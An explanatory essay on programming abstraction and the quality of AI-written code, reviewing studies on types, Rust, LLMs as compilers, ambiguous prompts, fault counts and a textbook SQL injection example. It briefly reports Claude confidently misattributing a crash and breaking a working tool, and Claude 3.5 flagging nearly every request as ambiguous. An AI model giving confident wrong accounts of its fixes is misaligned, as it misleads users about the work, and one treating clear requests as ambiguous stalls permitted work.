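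Two other studies are less favorable. In an experiment by Hanenberg that Ray and colleagues describe, 48 students spent 27 hours writing a parser, a program that analyzes the structure of text, in a language made for the experiment. Students whose version of the language checked types before the program ran took longer, and their code was not significantly better. A later study, also called *To Type or Not to Type*, compared TypeScript and JavaScript projects on GitHub. Bug fixes made up 20.6% of commits in the TypeScript projects and 12.6% in the JavaScript ones. Type declarations are unlikely to be causing bugs. It is more likely that teams choose TypeScript for larger and harder projects, or that TypeScript teams label their bug fixes more carefully.

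### Rust on Android

The strongest evidence that a programming language can improve quality comes from Google's Android operating system. Its low-level parts were traditionally written in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not access. An error of this kind caused the CrowdStrike crashes, and attackers can often use such errors to take control of a device.

Google writes a growing share of its new low-level code in Rust. Rust gives programmers about as much control over the machine as C++ does, but its compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and the finished program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of Android's Rust code.

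Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company ThreatDown reports that they fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over six years. By November 2025 the share was below 20%, according to Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, before it reached any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, but even if five or six cases would be typical for this much Rust and Google found only one by chance, the Rust rate would still be about 900 times lower. People have also spent far longer searching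 the C and C++ code for flaws, so Rust's real advantage may be smaller, but the longer search is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

Rust code also did better on measures not specific to memory. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. These results are less certain than the memory figures, because engineers may prefer Rust for new, self-contained components and leave the most tangled old ones in C++. Google did limit the comparison to its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages.

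### Height and guarantees

These results suggest that the level of abstraction matters much less than what a layer guarantees and checks. Rust and TypeScript are at about the same level as C++ and JavaScript, respectively, but each prevents or reports mistakes that its counterpart allows. Python is far above C but had nearly as many bug fixes in total. Its large advantage was in memory errors, which it guards against.

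Fortran's compiler listed statements that broke the rules of the language, together with the type of error, but it did not require programmers to declare their variables. If someone typed `TOTL` instead of `TOTAL`, the compiler treated it as a new variable. Later versions let programmers turn on a check for undeclared variables, which made the language safer without making it more abstract.

The defenders of abstraction are therefore right that moving to a higher level has not generally made software worse. But this does not show that the next step will be harmless. The earlier steps worked partly because compilers reliably translated source code, and whether prompting a language model offers a similar guarantee is a separate question.

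The most serious objection to this reading is confounding, which means that something other than the language may explain the differences. Ray and colleagues warned that certain kinds of people may prefer functional languages such as Haskell, in which programs consist mainly of mathematical functions. If careful programmers choose Haskell, its projects will have fewer bugs even if the language has no effect. The task matters too, since people use C for operating systems and JavaScript for web pages. Berger and colleagues add that 10% of the developers made half of the commits, and that bug-fix rates tend to fall as a project gets older, which favors languages with many old projects. Gao's study avoids most of these problems by checking the same code with and without types, and Google's study reduces them. The GitHub comparisons can't remove these problems, so they are weak evidence for any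 ranking of languages.

Better checking can also make a language look worse. Google's Go language comes with a tool that finds race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of two simultaneous operations. In Ray's data, race conditions made up 92% of Go's timing-related bugs, the highest share of any language examined, probably because the tool helped developers find them.

A third difficulty is that higher-level languages usually also provide stronger safety guarantees. Python can manage memory automatically largely because it hides memory addresses from the programmer. Someone who moves from C to Python gets both the higher level and the protection, so comparing the two languages can't fully separate their effects. Rust provides strong protection without hiding memory addresses, but it appeared decades later, and many programmers find it hard to learn.

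Finally, the usual measures are biased against high-level code, because each line does more. If the 1957 Fortran job had contained one fault in either form, that would be one fault in 47 lines of Fortran or in about 1,000 lines of assembly. The Fortran version would have about 21 times as many faults per line, even though it did the same work equally well. Faults per feature would be a fairer measure, but hardly anyone uses it. By that measure, high-level languages have probably done better than the GitHub studies suggest. But programmers used some of the effort they saved to write much larger programs, so the total number of faults could still rise.

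## Is prompting a model just another step up in abstraction?

Fortran's success depended on programmers trusting the compiler enough to stop reading its output, and they have shipped compiled code unread since the 1950s. Shipping AI-written code unread continues that practice only if a language model is a compiler for English; otherwise, someone still needs to check the code.

### The model as a compiler

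In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "the hottest new programming language is English". Vivek Haldar developed the idea in *LLMs are compilers*, arguing that a model translates English into C++ or Java as a compiler translates C++ or Java into assembly. Copilot had solved half of a set of beginners' programming problems from the text alone, and 80% after someone reworded the ones it had failed. When its code was wrong, programmers tended to adjust the prompt or start again instead of debugging it. Haldar accepted that models still made mistakes, but expected them to become as reliable as compilers eventually.

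Marcondes, Almeida and Novais (2023), in *Large Language Models*, proposed that models could be compilers for a fourth generation of programming languages. Programmers would fix faults by editing the prompt rather than the generated code. The authors did not consider ChatGPT such a compiler, partly because it produced source code rather than a finished program. Its responses to the same classroom problem also varied between two attempts. The first was a request for missing details, and the second was a program. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on models and compilers, still calls the model "the ultimate compiler front-end", meaning the part that reads what the programmer wrote.

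Models have improved enormously since 2023. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, mentions a group that produced a working imitation of the GNU COBOL compiler, 70,000 lines of Rust, in three days. The objection that models are not capable enough to replace a compiler is therefore much weaker now, but other objections do not depend on how capable models are. One way to judge them is to imagine a model that always returns the same code for the same prompt, and ask how it would still differ from a compiler.

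### Different code on every run

In *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction*, Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, compared the arrival of LLMs to the move from assembly to the first high-level languages. But he wrote that programmers are also, in a colleague's phrase, "moving sideways into non-determinism". He could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, while running a stored prompt again may not produce the same behavior.

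The variation arises because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a short piece of text) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that two runs may differ only in a variable's name or may use entirely different algorithms.

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. This happens because graphics processors run many calculations at once, and small differences in timing can affect the result. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) adds that users cannot set GPT-5's temperature.

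Much of this variation is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment. The versions differed in names, comments and layout, but all were correct. Similarly, a new version of a C compiler often produces different machine code from the same source, and programmers don't mind because the program still does the same thing.

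A repeatable model would remove this difference, but it would solve less than Fowler's comparison suggests. Its choices could still be wrong, and changing one word of the prompt could still produce a very different program. Variation can even be useful, because it can reveal an ambiguous request that would go unnoticed if the model gave the same answer every time. ClarifyGPT, a research tool described in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), has a model write several solutions. If they differ, the tool treats the request as ambiguous and sends the user a question. This raised GPT-4's score on a set of short programming problems from 71% to 81%.

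### No definition of a correct translation

Suppose a shop's manager asks for a program to "remove duplicate customers from the list". The sentence is clear enough for conversation, but it leaves many choices open:

- Are two records duplicates if the names match, the email addresses match, or everything matches?
- Do capital letters, stray spaces and misspellings count as differences?
- Do two customers with no email address match each other?
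- Should the program keep the oldest record, the newest or the most complete, or merge them?
- Does the order of the list matter?
- Should the program change the stored list or return a shorter copy?
- What happens to the orders that belong to a deleted record?

Program A compares email addresses, ignores capitals and keeps the first record it finds:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    seen = set()
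    result = []
    for c in customers:
        email = c["email"].lower()
        if email not in seen:
            seen.add(email)
            result.append(c)
    return result
```

Program B compares names and keeps the last record:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    latest = {}
    for c in customers:
        latest[c["name"]] = c
    return list(latest.values())
```

Here is what they do with the same five records, listed from oldest to newest:

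| Record | Name | Email | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Byron | ada@example.com | Keeps | Removes |
| 2 | Ada Byron | ADA@example.com | Removes | Keeps |
| 3 | Ben Okoro | okoro@example.com | Keeps | Removes |
| 4 | Cleo Okoro | okoro@example.com | Removes | Keeps |
| 5 | Ben Okoro | ben@example.org | Keeps | Keeps |

Both programs return three customers, so a test that only counts customers would pass both. But they agree on just one record. Program A deletes Cleo because she shares an address with Ben. Program B keeps her but assumes that both Bens are the same person. If they are father and son, Program B has also deleted a customer. Neither program contradicts the manager's sentence, so neither is definitely a mistranslation.

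A Python implementation has no such freedom. The language's definition requires a dictionary to keep an entry in its original position when its value changes, so program B must return records 2, 5 and 4, in that order. An implementation that returned 2, 4 and 5 would have a bug, even if that order looks sensible. Removing duplicates also has a fixed meaning in SQL. `SELECT DISTINCT` drops a row only if it matches another in every selected column, so all five records stay if the record number is one of those columns.

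Programming languages also have gaps in their definitions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as adding 1 to the largest whole number a variable can hold. After one of these, the program may do anything. In another 52 cases, the compiler may choose between several results. A programmer can learn to avoid these gaps because the standard describes them, but nobody can write a complete list of the gaps in English.

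Dijkstra made a similar argument in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He called formal notation "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense" that people easily miss in their own language. He also suspected, wrongly, that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to build. His point about ambiguity doesn't depend on that forecast, and it applies equally to a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt.

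Experiments can measure how often ambiguity causes trouble. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks to make them ambiguous. One of the rewritten tasks closely resembles the customer list. It asks for a program to "remove duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, which could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or dropping every repeated number, giving 1, 3, 5.

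The researchers asked each model for five solutions per task and counted how many pairs of solutions gave different test results. On one set of tasks, 14% of GPT-4's pairs conflicted with the original wording and 28% with the ambiguous wording. For DeepSeek-V3, the share rose from 7% to 17%. Ordinary bugs contribute to these rates, because two solutions also conflict if they fail different tests. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones probably produce fewer bugs, but they would still have to interpret the same ambiguous wording.

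The effect on correctness was smaller. Ambiguous wording reduced the share of first attempts that solved the task as originally intended by about 7 percentage points on average, or about 4 points without GPT-4. GPT-4's scores on two of the three sets fell by around 30 points for every type of ambiguity, which suggests a problem other than the ambiguity itself. The other models usually produced the intended result about as often as with the original wording, so a vague request risks failure but is far from certain to fail.

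A model could become a true compiler stage if its input left nothing open. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, designed a language in which programmers write only specifications, and they state the condition precisely. For every permitted input *x* and any two outputs *o*₁ and *o*₂:

if *q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂), then *o*₁ = *o*₂

*q*(*x*, *o*) means that output *o* satisfies the specification for input *x*. At least one such output must also exist. Two lines are enough to specify the largest number in a list: the result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger. The manager's sentence fails the condition because the results of programs A and B both satisfy the sentence.

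In Djinnlang, the model writes the code along with a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification, so programmers rarely need to read the code. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this only moves the bugs into the specification. They reply that contradictory requirements at least cause an error before the program runs. But if a consistent, unambiguous specification treated customers with the same email address as duplicates, the program would still delete Cleo's record. Djinnlang also supports Dijkstra's guess that people who started with natural language would have to work their way back to a formal one.

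### People keep the code, not the prompt

Programmers normally store source code and throw away the machine code, which they can regenerate from the source. With AI-written code they usually do the opposite, saving and later editing the generated source but not keeping the prompt. *Prediction*, an essay that compares source code to assembly, forecasts that people will instead keep a description of the program and stop looking at the source.

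A repeatable model would make that easier but would not be enough. A coding agent's output depends on the project's files at the time, earlier messages and any edits people have made by hand. To rebuild the project from its prompts, someone would have to replay hundreds of them in order, and rewording an early one could change everything after it. In Djinnlang, programmers can discard the code and generate it again, but only because the specification fully determines what the program does.

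This difference matters for software quality. Hardly anyone cares whether a compiler's output is easy to read, because developers make their next change to the source. As long as developers make their next change to the AI-written code itself, by hand or with an agent, its maintainability matters as much as that of human-written code.

### Errors without a warning

A compiler reports code that breaks the rules of its language, but a model will usually turn a mistaken or incomplete request into code that looks reasonable. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a post by an engineer at the security company, gives an example from Vendetect, his tool for finding copied code. When Vendetect crashed on a user's files, the user asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, rewrote the function and submitted a detailed, confident explanation.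 The change stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any results.

The function had been fine. The user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS treats as the same name by default. This is one case involving a 2025 model, and a human newcomer could have made the same mistake. Vendetect's existing tests also failed on the new code, so anyone who ran them would have seen that something was wrong.

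The same post describes a subtler case. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated a C function that adds 1 to a number into the obvious Python. In Python the number can keep growing, while in C going past the largest value is undefined. None of the responses mentioned this difference. The Python version is still a legitimate translation, because C allows anything to happen at that point. It would be wrong only if the original program relied on one particular compiler's behavior, and the models had no access to that information.

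A model that always gave the same output for the same prompt could make all these mistakes just as silently. Repeatability would only make the mistakes easier to investigate, because developers could reproduce them.

### How reliable are compilers?

Compilers make silent errors too. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid behaviors the C standard leaves undefined or unspecified, so each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the others, the compiler that produced that version almost certainly had a bug.

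Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The version of the GCC compiler shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux produced code that evaluated 1 as greater than 255. C defines how to compare those two values, so this could not be a valid interpretation of the program.

They also ran a million random programs through successive versions of two major compilers. The newest GCC mistranslated about 54 per million and the newest LLVM about 2, although one earlier LLVM release had mistranslated 7.5%. These rates do not apply directly to everyday programming. Csmith makes errors more likely by deliberately producing unusual combinations of features. On the other hand, the newest versions look better because the compiler teams had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found.

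CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts have been mathematically proved correct, did better. Csmith found several errors in early versions, all in parts the proof did not cover or in assumptions it relied on. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time on the version then under development. The proof covers the translation from C to machine code, so if a C program deletes the wrong customers, the correctly compiled version will too.

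Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that ordinary compilers have bugs but sees the important difference in how errors are fixed. Developers can find the fault in a compiler's code, repair it and add a test that stops it from returning. Nobody can yet find and correct the numbers inside a model that caused it to misread a request. A vendor can retrain the model, but that may change its behavior elsewhere.

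The scale of use also matters. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) argues that a compiler must fail far less than once in a billion runs, and notes that GitHub reported running 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023. If each job ran a compiler once and the compiler was 99.9% reliable, 15 jobs an hour would produce a faulty program. Holding models to this standard is a little unfair, because developers generate a piece of code once, test it and keep it, so the model doesn't have to get it right again on every build.

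That makes the tests very important. The group that imitated the COBOL compiler had an existing compiler to compare with, and Fowler says good regression tests, which check that old behavior still works, are extremely valuable in such work. The shop has no earlier program that removes the right customers, so someone has to decide what should happen to Cleo before writing a test for it. If the same model writes both the code and the test, both may contain the same wrong assumption.

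### What about human programmers?

Defenders of AI-written code can reasonably reply that a human programmer also has to interpret the manager's sentence. One programmer might well write program A and another program B, and the same programmer might choose differently a year later. Companies have managed for decades despite this variation.

According to Ian Cooper, larger organizations once had programmers who specified the code and separate "coders" who wrote it, and compilers took over much of the coders' work. Programmers working independently can make the same mistake. Yang, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of one program shared a substantial number of errors. In tests with Csmith, by contrast, no two unrelated compilers produced the same wrong output.

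The reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI-written code because prompts are ambiguous. But it undermines the compiler analogy because it compares the model to a colleague, and teams generally review and test what colleagues write. For example, a team that gave a new employee a one-sentence instruction to delete customer records would check the result.

People also have an advantage over models because they often ask what the sentence means. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* cites an older study in which models wrote code without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) created 419 ambiguous tasks by deleting necessary details from programming problems, and told six models to ask a question whenever something was unclear. The models still struggled, especially when a task had several gaps. Giving them more time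 to reason improved their code but barely improved their questions. When the researchers supplied the missing details, the models did almost as well as with the complete problem.

A useful model has to question ambiguous requests without also questioning clear ones. In the tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 called almost every request ambiguous, whether or not it was. None of these studies compared the models with people on the same tasks, and the strongest models of late 2026 may ask better questions, so the human advantage could be smaller than it looks.

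Another difference is that, depending on how people use the model, they may not know what rules their program follows. A programmer who chooses to match customers by email has usually thought about it and may remember the choice when Cleo complains. A developer who reads the model's code can also learn about the choice. With vibe coding, where nobody reads the code, the program deletes Cleo's record under a rule that nobody at the shop knows about.

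## Does AI-written code contain more bugs and design flaws?

Shipping AI-written code without reading it is riskier if it contains more faults than human-written code. Several research teams have counted the faults in both, and they disagree about which has more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they asked the models to write and which human code they used for comparison.

### Two studies that disagree

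In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) collected 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from about 17,000 GitHub projects. They had three models write each function again from its description. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was the ChatGPT model of April 2023, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, two fairly small models that anyone can download. They then ran static analysis on the original and AI-written versions, using Pylint for Python and PMD for Java, with style rules switched off.

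In the table, the figures per 1,000 lines come from dividing the study's totals by the average length of the functions.

| Author | Python functions with a warning | Python warnings per 1,000 lines | Java functions with a warning | Java warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 118 | 34% | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 94 | 35% | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 217 | 70% | 163 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 451 | 27% | 90 |

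On average, the three models wrote slightly fewer flawed functions than people in Python and many more in Java. This difference has more to do with the models than with the languages. Qwen had the most flawed functions in Python and the fewest in Java, and without DeepSeek, the models' average would have been better than people's in Java too.

The models' functions were also about half as long as the human ones. In Java, Qwen had fewer flawed functions than people but a third more warnings per line. It is hard to say which measure is fairer, because the researchers did not run the code to check whether the shorter functions did the same job as the longer ones.

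Few of the warnings point to something that would make a program fail. Almost half of the warnings for human Python code came from a single rule, which flags code that uses the internal parts of a class from outside it. Developers often do this on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls from 429,000 warnings to 227,000, compared with 178,000 for ChatGPT. The models' most common fault in Python was an input that the function never used. The models were given only a description of each function, which may not make clear what an input is for, so the experiment itself probably caused some of these warnings.

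Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, reached a more favorable result. They gave the August 2024 version of GPT-4o Python puzzles from a collection of 10,000 taken from websites such as Codeforces, then used SonarQube to compare its programs with human solutions.

On the introductory puzzles, human programs contained 89% of the "bugs" SonarQube found, and programs that GPT-4o wrote from the problem alone contained 8%. The rest were in programs from two other versions of the experiment, in which the model saw examples or had extra training. On the competition puzzles, human programs contained 95% of the bugs and GPT-4o's contained 1%. GPT-4o's programs had a larger share of the code smells than human programs on the introductory puzzles (51% versus 22%), but a smaller share on the competition puzzles (32%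 versus 40%).

The researchers also ran 15 programs from each group. All the human programs passed their tests, but only eight of GPT-4o's did, even though SonarQube had found far fewer "bugs" in GPT-4o's code. A program can give the wrong answer without breaking any of SonarQube's rules. Fifteen programs is a small sample, and the human programs were likely to pass because they came from a collection of working solutions. GPT-4o's pass rate rose to 87% when its prompt included human solutions to the same puzzle, but that hardly tests its ability to write code.

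The different human baselines probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. People who solve puzzles on these sites want a correct answer and have little reason to make the code tidy, since nobody will maintain it. Cotroneo's functions came from popular projects that other people use and change. The tasks also differed, since a puzzle is self-contained and a function from a project often depends on code the model wasn't given. GPT-4o was also newer and stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model in Cotroneo's study. The studies used different analysis tools as well, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

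### AI-written code in real projects

People choose which AI-written code to keep, and often edit it first. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such code in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and filtered out irrelevant mentions, which left 19,816 files. For each file, they looked for two human-written files in the same project and language, of similar length where possible.

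CodeQL raised 11% more alerts per 1,000 lines in AI-written code than in human code (12.81 against 11.58). The rates for errors, the most serious of its three main alert levels, were almost identical (0.84 against 0.85). The gap was wider for security alerts. AI-written JavaScript had more than twice as many alerts per 1,000 lines as human JavaScript (13.98 against 6.25), but AI-written Python had fewer than human Python (18.63 against 21.71), and AI-written Java also had fewer than human Java.

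The AI-written functions were longer than the human ones, averaging 8.2 statements against 5.6, whereas Cotroneo and colleagues found the reverse. The AI-written functions had barely higher cyclomatic complexity (2.62 against 2.47). They also contained less duplicated code (19% of lines against 26%), but the human sample had almost twice as many files, often from the same projects, so there were more chances to find a match.

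The real differences may be larger than these small ones, because some code in each group probably belongs in the other. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that 12 to 15 of every 100 files classified as AI-written were not. Most of the code came from ChatGPT, in projects up to 2025, so the study covers little of what coding agents now produce.

### Redoing work that people had done

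*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had models redo 212 real commits from eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The commits comprised 187 bug fixes, typically about four lines long, and 25 small feature additions. GPT-4o and two smaller models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, each had one attempt at a commit, given the old file, the name of the function and a description of the task, usually the original commit message.

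Static analysis found 159 issues in GPT-4o's versions and 61 in the human ones. But 71 of GPT-4o's were undeclared names and other errors that usually stop a program from compiling. A developer would notice these at once, and a coding agent that runs the compiler could usually fix them. Without them, GPT-4o's versions had 88 issues, still more than the 61 in the human ones. GPT-4o's code had slightly fewer possible null-pointer errors than the human code (18 against 23) but almost twice as many unsafe conversions between data types (64 against 34).

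Two PhD students then read all the patches. They judged 69 of GPT-4o's 212 to be correct, along with 48 of Qwen3-Coder's and 34 of Ministral3's. The patches did much better on the projects' own tests. In FFmpeg, GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 of the test suites that the researchers could run, yet only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches were correct, so at least 46 wrong patches passed. Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so even a patch that changes nothing can pass.

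The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets their first attempt against a patch the project had already accepted, which people may also have needed several attempts to write. Some instructions were also poor. One was only "Fix a use after free", meaning that the program was using memory it had already released. Another specified a function that returns 0 when its input is of the wrong type. All three models followed this instruction, while the human version returned −1. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o needed supervision, but weak evidence about an agent that can run the code and try again.

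### Missing classes and repeated code

A program can pass every test and still have a poor design. Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, compared solutions to one university assignment, a Java version of the board game Kalah. In Kalah, each player has six small pits called houses and a larger one called a store, and tries to collect the most seeds.

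In object-oriented design, programmers divide a program into classes, each of which describes one kind of thing and what it can do. The researchers identified six concepts in the rules that could each be a class: the board, the game, the player, the pit, the house and the store. They compared projects by three recent models with postgraduates' projects from 2024 and from 2021, before AI coding tools were common. Each model made 90 attempts with detailed design advice and had up to five chances to repair each one that failed. The table covers only projects that passed all 19 tests.

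| Author | Passing projects | Concepts with a class (median) | Projects with a class for houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 93 | 5 | 78% |
| Students, 2024 | 57 | 4 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 2 | 12% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer code smells per line than the students, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more. In all three models' programs, the largest class typically held 41% to 52% of the code, compared with 31% in the 2021 projects. A program without a class for houses has no obvious place to add a special rule for one house later.

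However, the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro programs were typically 160 to 300 lines long, and a game that short may not need a class for every noun in its rules. The assignment was for a course on maintainability, so the students had a good reason to show this kind of design. The researchers measured the designs but did not have anyone try to change the programs.

The models' designs also depended on the prompt. Without design advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically wrote the whole game as one class. It wrote two classes when the prompt asked for a clear object-oriented design, and four when the prompt gave detailed advice. A user who doesn't know to ask for a good design is therefore likely to get a worse one.

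The 2024 students could use ChatGPT and similar tools, and their projects had fewer of the six concepts and more code smells per line than the 2021 students' projects. This is consistent with the critics' view that AI makes human work worse too, but nobody recorded which students used AI, and the two classes may have differed in other ways.

Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, studied much larger programs. One of the researchers used the coding tool Cursor to generate ten web, mobile and utility projects, totaling 169,646 lines, and wrote none of the code by hand. In a pilot study with looser prompting, programs had failed to run or developed serious logical errors as they grew. For the final projects, the researcher had Cursor plan the features and then build them one at a time, testing each before starting the next. On average, the finished projects met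 91% of their requirements.

SonarQube raised 4,805 issues in these projects. The researchers dismissed 1,612 of them as false alarms, including warnings about underscores in a WordPress plug-in's class names, where WordPress recommends using them. The remaining 3,193 amount to about 19 per 1,000 lines. A second tool, CodeScene, found 1,305 issues, and only 133 overlapped with SonarQube's. Common problems included duplicated code, long and complex functions, and poor error handling.

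The study has no human-written projects for comparison, so it can't show whether 19 issues per 1,000 lines is unusually high. The sample prompts specify working features and modern-looking screens, but never short functions or shared code. The results therefore show what Cursor produces when a person checks that everything works but pays little attention to the code's design.

### CodeRabbit's 1.7 times

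The company CodeRabbit reports a much larger gap between AI and human code than Mao and colleagues do. Its *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 public pull requests that showed signs of an AI co-author with 150 that did not. The AI group had 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

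CodeRabbit sells AI code review and recommends its own product as part of the solution. This doesn't make its numbers wrong, but the company also classified the issues using its own review categories. These range from mistakes in business logic to inconsistent names and spacing, so a misplaced space and a wrong price each count as one issue in the total. An issue raised in a review also isn't necessarily a confirmed fault.

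The rates are per pull request, not per line. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer on average, they would have 1.7 times as many issues even if every line were equally good. CodeRabbit calculated its margins of error with a Poisson model, which assumes that issues occur independently and at a steady rate. But pull requests with unusually many issues were much more common in the AI group, and when issues cluster like this, the true margins of error are wider than the model gives. CodeRabbit also acknowledges that some of the "human" pull requests may contain AI-written code.

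### When AI gets the harder tasks

Even a perfect count of faults can mislead if AI and people do different work. In an invented example, a company merges 100 changes by people and 100 by AI. For both, 5% of the easy changes and 20% of the hard ones contain a fault, but the company gives AI more of the hard ones, so more of AI's changes contain a fault.

| Author | Easy changes | Faulty easy changes | Hard changes | Faulty hard changes | Total faulty |
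|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 8 of 100 |
| AI | 40 | 2 (5%) | 60 | 12 (20%) | 14 of 100 |

AI appears to be 1.75 times as faulty as people, slightly more than in CodeRabbit's result, although it is exactly as good at both kinds of task. The overall rate is

(share of easy changes × 5%) + (share of hard changes × 20%)

so it rises whenever the share of hard changes rises. To remove the effect, the company could compare easy changes with easy ones and hard with hard, or work out both rates for the same mix. With half of each kind, both groups would have a rate of 12.5%.

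The bias can also favor AI if people keep the hard tasks for themselves. This may have happened in the projects that Mao and colleagues studied, where commits with AI-written code were much smaller than human ones and less likely to come in the month before a release. CodeRabbit's figures could be biased in either direction because it did not match the two groups by task.

Cotroneo, Santa Molison, Chong, Zhang and their colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same tasks that people had done. But in the first three studies, the models mostly worked from a short description, without the tools and feedback that a developer would have. A fair comparison needs to match both the tasks and the working conditions, and no study here does.

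### How current are the results?

Most of the evidence is about old models. Cotroneo's ChatGPT results are from 2023, and the GPT-4o that Santa Molison and Chong tested is from 2024. CodeRabbit's comparison is a year old and combines all AI tools. Kashif and colleagues let Cursor choose the model automatically, so their results can't be attributed to a particular model. Zhang's study is the most recent and used models accessed in March 2026, but none of the seven studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

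Zhang and colleagues also gave the Kalah assignment to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In 90 attempts each, neither model produced a program that passed all the tests, even with five chances to repair it. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 90 of its attempts with the same prompt. The high failure rates from the GPT-4o studies are therefore a poor guide to how often current models write incorrect code. The missing classes are more recent evidence against AI-written code, because GPT-5.4 left them out of working programs, but this evidence comes from only one small game.

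## Is AI-written code less secure?

A program with a security flaw usually works normally until someone attacks it, so users and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the flaw. Someone who reads the code might spot it, but in vibe coding the developer doesn't read the code, so the program's security depends on what the model writes by default.

### How SQL injection works

Suppose the online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address, using this line of Python:

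```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'")
```

The line pastes whatever the customer typed into a database query. If Ada types `ada@example.com`, she gets her own orders. But if an attacker types `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the email address, and the rest becomes part of the query. Since '1' always equals '1', every row matches, and the attacker sees every customer's orders. This is called SQL injection. The repair is short:

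```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The database now receives the query and the address separately. It looks for a customer whose address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

A model learns to write code by predicting the text of existing code, much of it public. Programmers have published many lines like the first one, in tutorials, old projects and finished products. The safe and unsafe versions also give the same result for Ada, so training a model to pass tests won't teach it to prefer the safe one unless some of the tests include attacks.

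Models have become fairly good at avoiding SQL injection, perhaps because the fix is always much the same. They passed 83% of the tasks that tested for it in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* from Veracode, which sells security tools.

### The first experiments

The first well-known study was *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Pearce and colleagues. They gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks chosen because serious security weaknesses were likely, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable, according to Kadam. Because of how the tasks were chosen, this doesn't mean that 40% of Copilot's everyday code was vulnerable. The study also didn't compare Copilot with people doing the same tasks. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment in 2023, the insecure share had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

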